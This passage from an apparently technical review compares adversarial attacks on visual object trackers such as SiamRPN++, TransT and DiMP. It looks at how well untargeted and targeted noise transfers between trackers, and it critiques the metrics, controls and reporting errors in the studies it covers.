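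On GOT-10k, ABBG lowers ROMTrack's AO from 0.729 to 0.006 and MixFormer's from 0.696 to 0.002. So there are clearly changes that defeat both trackers almost completely, but neither the IoU attack's random search nor CSA's transferred noise produces them. ABBG also lowers the AO of TransT-M, a later version of TransT, to 0.027. Its noise on that tracker is fainter than RTAA's, with a structural similarity of 0.895 on VOT2022.

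Ye and colleagues had already reported a similar result for MixFormer, whose AO fell from 0.716 to 0.048 under RTAA. They don't explain how they ran RTAA, which needs classification labels, on a tracker that doesn't output them, so they must have changed either the loss or the tracker's output. The number is still believable, because ABBG reaches an even lower score with gradients from the same kind of tracker.

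Robustness can also differ between versions of the same tracker. TransT-M loses 20.0% under the IoU attack, compared with 26.4% for the original TransT, although the two have much the same structure.

### Three noise limits on drone videos

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues also varied how much noise the IoU attack may add. They attacked ROMTrack on the drone videos of UAV123 with three upper limits, the middle one being the original setting. All scores are out of 100.

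| Noise limit | AUC | Loss | Precision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.74 | – | 90.83 | – |
| 8,000 | 66.85 | 4.1% | 89.31 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 65.46 | 6.1% | 87.81 | 3.3% |
| 12,000 | 63.61 | 8.8% | 86.31 | 5.0% |

Raising the limit for the IoU attack by half, from 8,000 to 12,000, doubles the loss of AUC. SPARK's damage to TransT on UAV123 hardly changed over a sixteenfold range of limits. The study's abstract mentions that a change in noise level may make little difference to tracking, which is true of SPARK but not of the IoU attack.

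At the original limit, ROMTrack loses 6.1% here and 18.1% on GOT-10k. The benchmarks use different scores and videos, but the way the attack measures noise could also contribute to the difference. The limit applies to the whole frame, so if it is an L2 norm, the typical change per value falls from about 10 in a frame of 640 by 480 pixels to about 6 in one of 1,280 by 720. The tracker also reads only the search region, so when the object is small, as it often is in drone videos, most of the noise falls outside that region and has no effect. A limit per pixel, or one that covered only the search region, would make results from different benchmarks easier to compare.

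The cap of 10 steps toward heavier noise may also have weakened the attack by stopping the search too early in some frames. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues mention the cap only for this experiment, so the losses in the table may be lower than the original attack would cause.

On the videos still unfinished after 48 hours despite the cap, the search must have been stuck rather than slow. At the 0.65 seconds per frame that Hou and colleagues measured for the IoU attack against GRM, 48 hours would cover about 266,000 frames, far more than any one video contains. The cap limits only the steps toward heavy noise, so the program may have been stuck looking for starting noise that disturbed the tracker enough. If so, it would stall most often on the videos where random noise disturbs ROMTrack least.

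Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues restarted stalled runs without saving anything from them, so the scores are for an attacker who can abandon a bad start and try again. Their study covers more trackers than any other test of the IoU attack, but it doesn't report how many videos needed a restart or how many queries any of the attacks took. The number of queries needed against ROMTrack and MixFormer is therefore unknown.

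### Scores that rose under attack

Several scores improved under attack, for two different reasons. On VOT2022, the IoU attack raised the accuracy of TransT's boxes from 0.472 to 0.495, while robustness, the share of the video that the tracker follows successfully, fell from 0.772 to 0.569.

An attack can raise accuracy because the measure leaves out the frames after the tracker loses the object. Suppose a tracker has an overlap of 0.6 in the 50 easy frames of a video and 0.4 in the 50 hard ones, so its accuracy on the clean video is 0.5. If an attack makes it lose the object when the hard part begins, only the easy frames count, and its accuracy rises to 0.6 even though it fails on half the video. Something similar probably happened to TransT.

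This can't explain why MixFormer's boxes scored slightly better under CSA on the same benchmark. EAO rose from 0.303 to 0.308 and robustness from 0.780 to 0.791, so the tracker followed the object for slightly longer under attack. Ye and colleagues found a similar improvement on VOT2018, where TransT lost its object 72 times on clean video and 69 times under CSA. The most likely explanation is that the transferred noise shifts the boxes a little in no particular direction, which sometimes helps.

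These cases show roughly how far a score can move without a working attack. If ineffective noise can raise EAO by 1.7%, a drop of the same size is little evidence that an attack works. ROMTrack's 1.8% loss under CSA on GOT-10k is therefore hard to distinguish from no effect, although the metrics differ and neither study repeated its runs.

### The missing random-noise control

Neither Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report testing random noise as strong as their attacks, so we don't know how much of the performance loss they measured random noise alone would have caused.

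That share could be large. In the OTB100 control by Jia and colleagues, random noise alone reduced the AUC of SiamRPN++ by 9.2%, but that of DiMP by only 1.8%. Four of the seven trackers on GOT-10k lost between 8.8% and 10.3% under the full attack. Random noise might account for most of that loss if a tracker is as sensitive to noise as SiamRPN++, or for very little of it if the tracker is more like DiMP. The search probably does contribute to TransT's loss of 26.4%, which is nearly three times the largest loss that random noise caused on OTB100.

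A random-noise control would also help compare the trackers, because the IoU attack may add less noise against those that are easy to disturb. Testing each tracker with random noise as strong as its own attack used would show whether TransT is unusually sensitive to any noise or only to noise chosen against it. Training on noisy video might reduce a general sensitivity, but sensitivity to chosen noise would need a defence against adversarial noise.

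Yan and colleagues compared CSA with random noise on its own surrogate, SiamRPN++. CSA reduced the AUC on OTB100 to 0.349, while two strengths of Gaussian noise, both far more visible, reduced it to 0.553 and 0.389. The noise pattern therefore matters a great deal on the surrogate. They did not make this comparison on DaSiamRPN or DiMP, so it is unclear whether the pattern's effect transfers to those trackers.

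A simple test would be to give each victim the noise that CSA generated for a different video. This noise would have the same strength and texture but wouldn't fit the object in the frame. If MixFormer still lost 8.3% of its AO, CSA would only be making the picture noisier, and the loss wouldn't be evidence that a weakness of SiamRPN++ had carried over to MixFormer.

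## Untargeted perturbations carried from one tracker to another

CSA is one of several attacks that researchers have computed on one tracker and tested on others. A transfer attack works only if the noise exploits a weakness that both trackers share. Each attack compared here uses a single surrogate tracker.

### How to read a transfer table

The attack in *SPARK* takes the score of the box the tracker would choose on the clean frame and subtracts the highest score among candidates that don't overlap that box. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6. Once noise pushes the difference below zero, the tracker selects a box away from the object. SPARK takes ten gradient steps on every 30th frame. On the frames in between, it reuses the accumulated noise and corrects it with two more steps.

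The test uses three versions of SiamRPN++ with different backbones, the networks that turn an image into features. AlexNet is a small early network, MobileNetV2 is a light network designed for phones, and ResNet-50 is much deeper. The table gives the drop in precision on OTB100, on a 100-point scale. On clean video, precision is 85.3 with AlexNet, 86.4 with MobileNetV2 and 87.8 with ResNet-50.

| Surrogate | Victim: AlexNet | Victim: MobileNet | Victim: ResNet-50 |
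|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| MobileNet | 3.5 | 54.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 29.8 |

On the diagonal, the surrogate and the victim are the same tracker, so these are white-box results. The other six cells measure transfer. Noise from ResNet lowers the MobileNet version's score by 16.1 points, which is 30% of the 54.1-point drop caused by noise from MobileNet's own gradients. In the other five cells, this share is between 4% and 12%. Transfer also depends on direction, since noise from MobileNet lowers the ResNet version's score by only 2.7 points.

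To interpret a transfer result, a reader needs the victim's clean score, its white-box score and its score under random noise of the same strength. *SPARK* doesn't report the random-noise score, and leaving it out can be very misleading. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, when they extended their white-box attack RTAA to transfer. On VOT2018, perturbations generated on the ResNet version of SiamRPN++ lowered the EAO of the MobileNet version from 0.410 to 0.065, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.137, which accounts for 79% of the drop. Without the random-noise score, the attack would appear to transfer almost perfectly.

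### Changing only the backbone

To make its false labels, RTAA swaps "object" and "background" and shifts and resizes the correct box at random. The white-box version keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so values of 0.9 and 0.01 both become 1. For transfer, Jia and colleagues keep the relative sizes and use the step

G = L · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²

where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. If the loss is 2 and the gradient is (3, 4), the step is (0.24, 0.32). At a constant slope, this step would change the loss by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2, which is the whole loss. The attack then adds a fraction of the noise from earlier frames, on the theory that a mixture of noise from several frames will fit the surrogate less narrowly. The stated limit is a change of 10 per pixel value.

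The table shows AUC on OTB100 for the same three backbones. The paper calls the surrogate the "victim tracker", so readers have to swap the labels when comparing it with other work.

| Noise | Victim: AlexNet | Victim: MobileNet | Victim: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.666 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| Random | 0.611 | 0.531 | 0.667 |
| From AlexNet | – | 0.299 | 0.527 |
| From MobileNet | 0.571 | – | 0.531 |
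| From ResNet-50 | 0.546 | 0.251 | – |

Transferred noise does more harm than random noise in all six cases, but by widely varying margins. The MobileNet version loses 36 to 41 points on a 100-point scale, and random noise accounts for about 13 of them. The AlexNet version loses only 10 to 12 points, about half of which random noise accounts for. The ResNet version loses about 17 points, and random noise accounts for 3. RTAA with full access lowers the ResNet version's score by 66 points, so changing the backbone removes about three quarters of the damage.

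Jia and colleagues conclude that complex backbones make better surrogates because they learn more powerful features. ResNet is the best surrogate in both studies. But against the ResNet version, noise from AlexNet works slightly better than noise from MobileNet, and the gap is wider on the drone videos of UAV123 (0.504 against 0.532). The choice of victim matters at least as much as the choice of surrogate. In both studies, noise from either of the other backbones works best against MobileNet, which is also the most sensitive to random noise.

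The LaSOT results for this experiment are unusable. The transfer scores are almost identical to those for UAV123, apparently because someone copied them into the wrong rows. Taken literally, they would mean that the ResNet version tracks better under noise from MobileNet (0.532) than on clean video (0.494).

### Changing the tracker family

Jia and colleagues also applied noise from SiamRPN++ to SiamCAR, RT-MDNet, DiMP and TransT, which have different designs. SiamCAR is a Siamese tracker that predicts boxes directly, whereas SiamRPN++ corrects preset boxes called anchors. RT-MDNet classifies image patches as object or background and retrains its classifier during the video. The table gives AUC on OTB100, with RTAA's white-box result for each victim in the last column.

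| Victim | Clean | Random noise | Noise from SiamRPN++ | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamCAR | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.325 | 0.126 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.131 |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 0.064 |
| TransT | 0.690 | 0.654 | 0.577 | 0.164 |

SiamCAR loses about half its score and random noise hardly affects it, so it clearly shares the surrogate's weakness. (The paper's text gives SiamCAR's attacked score as 0.352, which would make the loss slightly smaller.) DiMP loses 22%, and random noise explains less than a tenth of that. RT-MDNet loses almost as much, 20%, but random noise causes two thirds of it. The attack therefore transfers better to DiMP than to RT-MDNet, and comparing only the clean and attacked scores would hide this difference.

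Random noise accounts for about a third of TransT's performance loss on OTB100. On LaSOT, the transferred noise lowers TransT's AUC from 0.654 to 0.435, while random noise lowers it to 0.560. Ye and colleagues found that CSA, computed on the same surrogate, reduced TransT's performance on OTB100 by only 4.2%, compared with 16% for RTAA. So a transformer tracker may still be vulnerable to other transferred attacks even if one transfers poorly.

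Changing the backbone can hinder transfer more than changing the tracker family. Noise from the ResNet version of SiamRPN++ lowers SiamCAR's score by 35 points more than random noise does, and DiMP's by 14 more, but the difference is only 6.5 points for SiamRPN++ with AlexNet. The usual versions of SiamCAR and DiMP have a ResNet-50 backbone, as the surrogate does, so transfer may depend more on shared features than on how the tracker uses them.

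Perturbations in *SPARK* barely transfer to older correlation-filter trackers. Noise generated on SiamRPN with AlexNet lowers precision on OTB100 by 0.2 points for MOSSE, 3.3 for KCF, 2.1 for BACF, 1.5 for STRCF and 0.9 for ECO. The first four use hand-designed features such as grey values and edge directions, while ECO uses features from a neural network. *SPARK* treats these drops as evidence of transfer, but it has no random-noise control, and random noise could easily have the same effect.

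### One perturbation for a whole video

In *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) obtained much stronger transfer with a different design. They trained a generator on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The generator processes only the template from the first frame and produces one noise pattern in 8 ms. The attacker adds this pattern to every search region in the video. For the transfer test, Nakka and Salzmann limited the change in each pixel value to 8.

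The training loss combines CSA's two aims, lower object scores and a smaller box, with a new "shift loss". SiamRPN++ scores candidates on a grid of 25 by 25 positions, and the shift loss trains the noise to make the tracker choose a specific wrong box, four positions from the centre. Repeated shifts move the search region off the object.

The table gives AUC scores out of 100 on OTB100. It includes the version of CSA that makes new noise for every search region. SiamMask is a Siamese tracker that also outlines the object, and SiamFC is an early Siamese tracker without anchors.

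| Tracker | Clean | CSA | One pattern, no shift loss | One pattern, with shift loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++, ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 69.0 | 34.8 | 38.7 | 14.9 |
| SiamMask, ResNet | 64.7 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 16.0 |
| SiamRPN++, MobileNet | 65.1 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 21.7 |
| SiamFC, AlexNet | 56.9 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 55.9 |

SiamMask does almost as badly as the surrogate. On VOT2018, it loses the object 1,298 times under the full attack, compared with 53 times on clean video. CSA lowers SiamMask's score even more than that of the tracker CSA was trained on. SiamFC loses at most one point. Random noise of this strength would probably not cause the other victims' losses, although Nakka and Salzmann didn't test it. In the RTAA study, random noise with a slightly higher limit lowered the score of SiamRPN++ with MobileNet by 13 points, far less than the 43 it loses here.

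*SPARK* also tests transfer from a ResNet surrogate to a MobileNet victim, so we can compare the attacks on nearly the same trackers. SPARK lowers the victim's precision by 16.1 points, CSA by 41.4, and the single pattern with shift loss by 57.4. The trackers alone therefore can't explain the weak transfer in *SPARK*.

One reason is that SPARK does less damage to ResNet, the surrogate, lowering its precision by 29.8 points, while the single pattern lowers it by about 73. SPARK's noise on this surrogate is also faint, changing each pixel value by about 1.7 on average. *SPARK* suggests, but doesn't test, that two gradient steps per frame are too few to produce noise that transfers. Extra steps might instead fit the noise more closely to the surrogate.

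The generators also learn from many videos, so they can't rely on details of a single frame, whereas SPARK fits its noise to the current frame. This probably helps transfer, but the attacks differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The shift loss is the only component that Nakka and Salzmann's table isolates, and adding it lowers the scores of both SiamMask and the MobileNet version by another 13 points.

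In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, Nakka and Salzmann (2022) noticed that the trained generator produces nearly the same pattern whatever the template, so an attacker can compute one pattern in advance and add it to any video. They describe patterns from SiamRPN++ as "highly effective" against SiamBAN, SiamCAR, DiMP and Ocean-online. This is plausible, since the noise in the RTAA study also transferred to SiamCAR and DiMP.

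Nakka and Salzmann attribute the transfer to using one pattern for all search images, which they say forces the generator to disrupt features of objects in general. Their own earlier results fit this explanation poorly. CSA makes different noise for every search image, yet it damaged SiamMask and the MobileNet version more than the shared pattern without the shift loss. Sharing a pattern saves computation, but it doesn't seem necessary for transfer between closely related trackers.

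### Transfer compared with querying

In the IoU attack paper, Jia and colleagues compared their query attack with transferred SPARK noise and white-box CSA, testing all three against SiamRPN++ with ResNet on OTB100. The 2024 RTAA study includes its own transferred attack on the same tracker, and the AUC drop matches the result for noise from AlexNet. The table gives the drops in points out of 100.

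| Attack | Access | AUC drop | Precision drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Victim's gradients | 37.2 | 44.3 |
| IoU attack | 21.2 queries per frame | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| RTAA | Surrogate with AlexNet | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| SPARK | Surrogate, probably with MobileNet | 6.6 | 2.7 |

The AUC drop of 6.6 that the IoU attack paper lists for SPARK is probably an error. For noise from MobileNet applied to ResNet, *SPARK* reports a precision drop of 2.7 and, for a separate, targeted attack, a success rate of 6.6%. The IoU attack paper gives the same two numbers, so its 6.6 seems to be the share of frames in which the box landed near a position that the attacker chose. The RTAA study later repeats both numbers, and the AUC of 0.629 that Hou and colleagues list for SPARK is the clean 0.695 minus the same 0.066.

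The precision drop of 2.7, about a tenth of the IoU attack's, appears to be correct but comes from one weak transfer attack. RTAA's transferred noise does nearly as much damage as the IoU attack, and differences in noise strength may explain the remaining gap. Random noise lowered the same tracker's AUC by 6.4 points in the IoU attack paper and by 2.8 in the RTAA study. After subtracting these losses, the IoU attack lowers AUC by 13.2 points and transferred RTAA by 14.0. The subtraction is rough, because the effects of random and chosen noise may not simply add up, but it gives no reason to think that querying does more damage here.

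Transfer works better than querying against DiMP. On OTB100, the IoU attack lowered DiMP's AUC by 7.9 points, while RTAA noise from SiamRPN++ lowered it by 15.4. Random noise lowered it by 1.2 points in both studies, so a difference in noise strength is less likely to explain the gap. On VOT2018, DiMP loses 42% of its EAO to the IoU attack and 59% to transferred RTAA. It may be hard to improve the noise using only the tracker's output boxes, while the gradients of even a rather different tracker give a useful direction.

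Transfer saves queries but not necessarily time. Jia and colleagues describe their transferred attack as faster than the IoU attack. But their own white-box version, which also computes new noise for each frame, runs at only 1.8 frames per second on SiamRPN++, or about 560 ms per frame. Hou and colleagues measured 150 ms for the IoU attack on the same tracker, though perhaps on different hardware. A lighter surrogate would help. *SPARK* recommends AlexNet because it allows attacks at about 23 frames per second on trackers with heavier backbones, compared with 6 to 8 when the attack uses those trackers' own gradients. But noise from AlexNet lowers those trackers' precision by only 6.7 and 2.0 points, so the faster attack loses most of its effect.

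### Possible causes of transfer loss

The backbone experiments come closest to isolating a cause for the noise's loss of effect, since the trackers keep the same general design. But each version has its own trained weights, and SiamRPN++ combines features from several layers when it uses ResNet. None of the studies trained the same network twice from different starting weights and tested noise made for one copy on the other. If the noise lost much of its effect in that test too, different weights alone would be enough to explain part of the loss.

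Nakka and Salzmann attribute their failure on SiamFC to its different backbone and output head, the part of the network that turns features into a box. This is a conjecture, because SiamFC differs from the surrogate in both respects. They could have tested it on SiamRPN, which combines AlexNet with anchors, but they attacked SiamRPN only with noise from its own gradients.

Other results suggest that the backbone matters more. In the RTAA study, SiamRPN++ with AlexNet has the same type of head as the surrogate, yet noise from ResNet affects it fairly little, while SiamCAR has a different head and loses half its score. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) also reports transfer between different heads. Noise trained on the anchor-free SiamFC++ lowered SiamRPN++'s overlap with the object's true path from 0.676 to 0.418, although the attack mainly aimed to steer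 the box.

Jia and colleagues partly blame online updates for the weak transfer to RT-MDNet, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of updates because RT-MDNet differs from SiamRPN++ in almost every other way too. *SPARK* has a better test. It adds an updating method called DSiam to each version of SiamRPN and applies noise made on the version without updates. Precision falls by 78.5 points with AlexNet, 56.8 with MobileNet and 37.1 with ResNet, compared with 78.9, 54.1 and 29.8 without updates. Updating gives no real protection in this test, and it seems to make the ResNet version more vulnerable, probably because the tracker learns from boxes that are already wrong.

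Yan and colleagues got much the same result when they applied CSA to DaSiamRPN with and without template updates. Both experiments add updates to a Siamese tracker, so they provide little evidence about DiMP, whose classifier depends much more on updates.

Crop size is another possible cause. If the surrogate's search region is 255 pixels wide and the victim's is 340, the attacker has to stretch the noise by a third, so a pattern that repeated every three pixels now repeats every four. The victim's backbone may respond differently to the stretched pattern. None of these studies varied crop size on its own, so its effect is unknown.

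*SPARK* tests what happens when the attacker doesn't know where the victim's crop lies. In its standard form, the attack uses the victim's last box to place the noise, even when the gradients come from a surrogate. This requires access to the victim's output, though it isn't a query attack because the attacker doesn't use the box to improve the noise. A variant without this access places the noise using the surrogate's box. Against SiamRPN with AlexNet, the variant lowered precision by 67.7 points, compared with 78.9 for the standard form. The gradients came from the same type of tracker in both cases, so the 11.2-point difference comes from misplaced noise, not from a difference in architecture.

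## Whether targeted attacks transfer between trackers

In *SPARK*, the untargeted attack kept 86% of its effect when the attacker had to guess where the victim's crop was. The targeted attack, which has to bring the box to a chosen place in every frame, kept only 62%. The attacker in that test took gradients from the same type of tracker as the victim. Few studies have measured whether an attacker can steer a tracker that differs from the surrogate, and their results disagree.

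### How to score a chosen path

A targeted attacker picks a path, with one position for each frame. The usual score is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box lies within 20 pixels of the chosen position. If that position is (200, 150), a box centred at (210, 165) is √(10² + 15²) ≈ 18 pixels away, so the frame counts as a success whatever the size of the box. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* also measures the average overlap (AO) between the tracker's box and a fake box that moves along the path, so the size has to match too.

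Both scores can credit an attack that had no effect, because a tracker that correctly follows the object also stays close to the path if the path runs near the object. Nakka and Salzmann avoid this in one of their tests by keeping the path 80 pixels to one side of the object and 80 pixels above or below it, a distance of 113 pixels. In *SPARK*, each position on the path is a random 1 to 10 pixels from the last, and in one published example the path spirals around the object. Readers therefore need to know how often the tracker would meet the path without the attack to interpret a targeted score.

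### SPARK's targeted noise on other backbones

The targeted version of SPARK works like the untargeted one, except that the candidate that must outscore the object has to be at the chosen position. The transfer test uses the same three versions of SiamRPN++ as the untargeted test. The table shows the share of frames on OTB100 in which the tracker's box came within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen path.

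| Surrogate | Victim: AlexNet | Victim: MobileNet | Victim: ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 74.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| MobileNet | 6.3% | 51.4% | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 23.8% |

*SPARK* describes this as limited transfer, but the numbers also fit no transfer. A much weaker attack, which takes one gradient step per frame on the victim itself, scored between 7.7% and 7.9% on these trackers. On the AlexNet version, taking that step on only a random tenth of the frames and reusing the noise in between still scored 6.6%. A tracker probably scores 6% to 7% by staying on the object while the path happens to be nearby. *SPARK* doesn't report the score on clean video, which would settle the question.

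The six transfer scores are also suspiciously similar. In the untargeted test, noise from ResNet did about eight times as much damage to the MobileNet version as noise from AlexNet did to the ResNet version. If the targeted noise steered the trackers at all, these pairs should also differ in the targeted test, but they score 6.5% and 6.7%.

Steering still works when the change to the tracker is smaller. With noise generated on SiamRPN without updates and applied to SiamRPN with the DSiam updating method, the box followed the attacker's path in 65.9% of frames with AlexNet and 44.4% with MobileNet. These rates are 88% and 86% of those on the surrogates themselves. The test shows that updating doesn't stop the steering, but it gives little evidence about transfer to a different network, because each victim shares its surrogate's backbone.

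### Steering tested on the surrogate alone

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) presented the Fast Attack Network (FAN), a generator trained on the early Siamese tracker SiamFC. In its targeted mode, FAN alters the template and the part of the search region on the attacker's chosen path, so that SiamFC's features for both resemble those of an image in which Gaussian noise replaces the object. The tracker should then find its best match on the path instead of on the object. FAN scored 42% on OTB100.

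It is unclear what this score measures. Liang and colleagues describe the path as the exact opposite of the object's motion, but their formula sets each chosen position to twice the object's previous position minus its current one. If an object moves from 100 to 103 to 106, the chosen positions are 97 then 100, so the path trails the object by six pixels. A tracker unaffected by the attack would still count as following the path in nearly every frame it tracked correctly, as long as the object moved less than 10 pixels per frame. The formula may be a misprint, since an opposite path would go from 97 to 94. But if the experiment used the formula as printed, the 42% is not evidence that the attack steered the tracker.

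Liang and colleagues applied FAN's noise to three other Siamese trackers, but their transfer table repeats the untargeted scores for SiamFC, so it appears to cover only the untargeted attack.

Nakka and Salzmann's first paper has the same gap. For targeted attacks, they give their generator an extra input that marks the direction in which the box should move. The attacker computes one noise pattern for each of 12 directions in advance, then adds to each frame the pattern that best matches the direction the box has to take. The table shows the results on SiamRPN++, the tracker that supplied the gradients, with a limit of 16 on the change in each pixel value. The fixed direction is diagonal, three pixels across and three up or down per frame.

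| Benchmark | Fixed direction | 113 pixels from the object |
|---|---|---|
| VOT2018 | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| OTB100 | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| UAV123 | 45.2% | 39.9% |

With the same noise limit, Nakka and Salzmann's untargeted attack left the box near the object in only 8% of frames on OTB100. Even with full access to the tracker, they could move the box off the object in almost all frames but put it on the chosen path only about half the time. Their transfer test used only the untargeted attack.

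Nakka and Salzmann (2022) claim that directional patterns computed on SiamRPN++ can steer black-box trackers, and they illustrate this with a sequence in which the victim's box moves in a fixed direction. Their victims include DiMP, so this is the most direct claim that steering transfers between tracker families, but one sequence can't show how often it works. The method also requires access to the victim's output, because the attacker needs the box's position to pick the next pattern.

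### A fake target that partly transfers

The attack in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* uses two fixed patterns that work on any video. The attacker adds one to the template, the tracker's stored picture of its target, and the other, a small patch, to the search region where the attacker wants the tracker to put its box. The patch acts as a fake target, and the first pattern makes the template match it.

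The attack needs both patterns to work. On the validation videos of GOT-10k, the overlap between the tracker's box and the fake target is 0.160 with only the patch, 0.156 with only the template pattern, and 0.840 with both. The tracker follows the fake target more closely than it follows the real object on clean video, where its average overlap (AO) is 0.760.

The surrogate is SiamFC++ with a GoogLeNet backbone. The next table shows the same study's results for the patterns on SiamFC++ versions with other backbones. The last column is the share of frames in which the box's overlap with the fake target exceeded the benchmark's threshold.

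| Backbone | Overlap with object, clean | Overlap with object, attacked | Overlap with fake target | Frames on fake target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (surrogate) | 0.760 | 0.153 | 0.840 | 89.0% |
| AlexNet | 0.720 | 0.496 | 0.327 | 33.6% |
| ShuffleNet | 0.766 | 0.496 | 0.409 | 42.6% |

Unlike *SPARK*, this study also includes a control with random patterns in place of the trained ones. With the random patterns, the surrogate's overlap with the fake target was 0.144 to 0.153, and 10% to 12% of frames counted as successes. The fake box probably overlaps the real one in some frames, for example when the object nearly fills the picture. Both victim trackers score well above this baseline, so the trained patterns steer them part of the time.

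After subtracting a baseline of 0.15, the AlexNet version keeps 26% of the steering effect and the ShuffleNet version 38%. The patterns' disruption of normal tracking transfers only slightly better, at 37% and 44%. In this experiment, steering transfers almost as well as disruption, which is very different from the result in *SPARK*.

One likely reason is that the attacks specify the chosen place differently. SPARK's noise covers the whole search region, and its pattern has to make the network score one particular position highest. The fake target is already in the chosen place, so a victim tracker that matches it to the altered template will output that position.

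But the attacks also differ in other ways. The fake target comes from 8,192 training steps on many videos, while SPARK takes two to ten steps per frame. The fake target is also much easier to see. Its structural similarity to the clean image is only 0.56 in the patch area, whereas SPARK changes each pixel value by less than 2 on average. Nobody has tested a faint fake target or a strong version of SPARK on the same victims, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

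The evidence on targeted transfer also covers only changes of backbone, among three versions of SiamFC++ that share the same general design. For SiamRPN, SiamRPN++ and Ocean, the study reports only how far the box moved off the real object. Ocean's AO fell from 0.672 to 0.237, but this doesn't show whether the box moved to the patch or somewhere else.

The study compares its 79.5% precision along the fake path on OTB100 with 69.2% for Nakka and Salzmann and 42.0% for Liang and colleagues. This ranking isn't reliable because each study used a different path. The 69.2% also seems to come from the wrong row, since Nakka and Salzmann reported that figure for VOT2018 and 53.7% for OTB100.

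### Why a chosen place is harder to reach

Far more tracker outputs miss the object than land near a chosen position. On SiamRPN++'s 25-by-25 grid, neighbouring positions lie eight pixels apart in the search region. If the object is in the centre and both it and every candidate box measure 64 by 64 pixels, a box overlaps the object at 15 × 15 = 225 positions and misses it completely at the other 400. If the attacker wants the box within 20 pixels of a chosen position, only 21 of the 625 positions qualify. An attack that pushed the box to a random position would therefore lose the object 64% of the time and reach the chosen area 3% of the time.

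Transferred noise may well disturb the victim tracker rather randomly. It lowers the real object's score because both networks recognise objects by similar features, but which wrong position then scores highest depends on details that the networks don't share.

Even if the attack caused the same grid shift in the victim as in the surrogate, the box could land somewhere else in the frame. Suppose the surrogate's crop covers 200 pixels of the frame, enlarged to 255. A shift of four grid positions is 32 pixels in the crop, or 25 in the frame. If the victim's crop covers 300 pixels, shrunk to 255, the same shift moves the box 38 pixels in the frame. The extra 13 pixels would help an untargeted attacker, but a targeted attacker overshoots and has to correct the error in the next frame.

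Trackers also penalise candidates far from the centre of the crop, because objects rarely move far between frames. When Nakka and Salzmann trained their untargeted noise to shift the box by 10 grid positions instead of 8, SiamRPN++'s AUC under attack rose from 15.7 to 22.6 on a 100-point scale. They attribute the rise to this penalty. A victim with a stricter penalty could reject a position that the surrogate would accept.

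The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks grows over the course of a video. An untargeted attack may need to push the object out of the search region only once, but a targeted attack has to keep the box on the chosen path frame after frame. If the box leaves that path, the attack scores nothing until the attacker brings it back.

Another variant of SPARK fits this explanation. In it, the attacker didn't know which object the user had marked and guessed the one nearest the centre of the first frame. The untargeted attack kept 90% of its effect and the targeted one 68%, so the missing information weakened the targeted attack much more, as it had with the misplaced crop.

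### What box-only queries reveal about a distant place

An attacker who can query the victim tracker doesn't need the noise to transfer. But the IoU attack and DIMBA are both designed only to make the tracker fail, and the overlap score that guides the IoU attack works badly for steering the tracker.

Suppose the tracker's box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the attacker wants to move it 300 pixels to the right. An obvious score is the IoU between the tracker's box and a box of the same size at the target position. The table shows this score for three positions of the tracker's box.

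| Position of the tracker's box | Distance to the chosen place | IoU with the chosen box |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 300 pixels | 0 |
| Halfway | 150 pixels | 0 |
| Nearly there | 60 pixels | 4,000/16,000 = 0.25 |

Suppose one noise pattern leaves the tracker's box on the object and another moves it halfway to the chosen place. The second box is much closer, but IoU doesn't distinguish between them, because neither overlaps the box at the chosen place and both score 0. The search gets a useful signal only within 100 pixels of that place. An untargeted search doesn't have this problem, because it starts at an IoU of 1.

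The attacker can avoid the zero-overlap problem by using the distance between the centres instead, which can be calculated from the box's coordinates. The attacker can also move the chosen box in small steps. If it starts on the object and moves three pixels across and three down per frame, its IoU with a box one step behind is still 9,409/10,591 = 0.89.

Neither fix lets the attacker see inside the tracker. Suppose the object scores 0.9 and the candidate at the chosen place scores 0.2. Noise that raises the candidate's score to 0.6 is progress, and an attacker with gradients or confidence scores could see it. But the tracker still returns the box on the object, so an attacker who sees only boxes may discard that noise. Small steps should help here as well, because the attacker then needs only a nearby candidate to outscore the object, and such candidates usually have high scores already.

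### The parallel with image classifiers

The belief that targeted attacks transfer poorly has a precedent in research on image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that untargeted noise transferred easily between large classifiers, but noise made to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another classifier. Computing the targeted noise on several classifiers at once made it transfer much more often.

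*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2021) weakened the finding further by showing that even simple attacks can transfer a chosen label quite well if they run for hundreds of steps and use a suitable loss. Earlier tests had often stopped after ten or twenty steps, before the attack reached full strength.

The tracker results may have the same weakness, since SPARK takes so few steps per frame. The classifier results make this explanation plausible but don't prove it, because a tracker has to predict the right position over many frames rather than output a single label.

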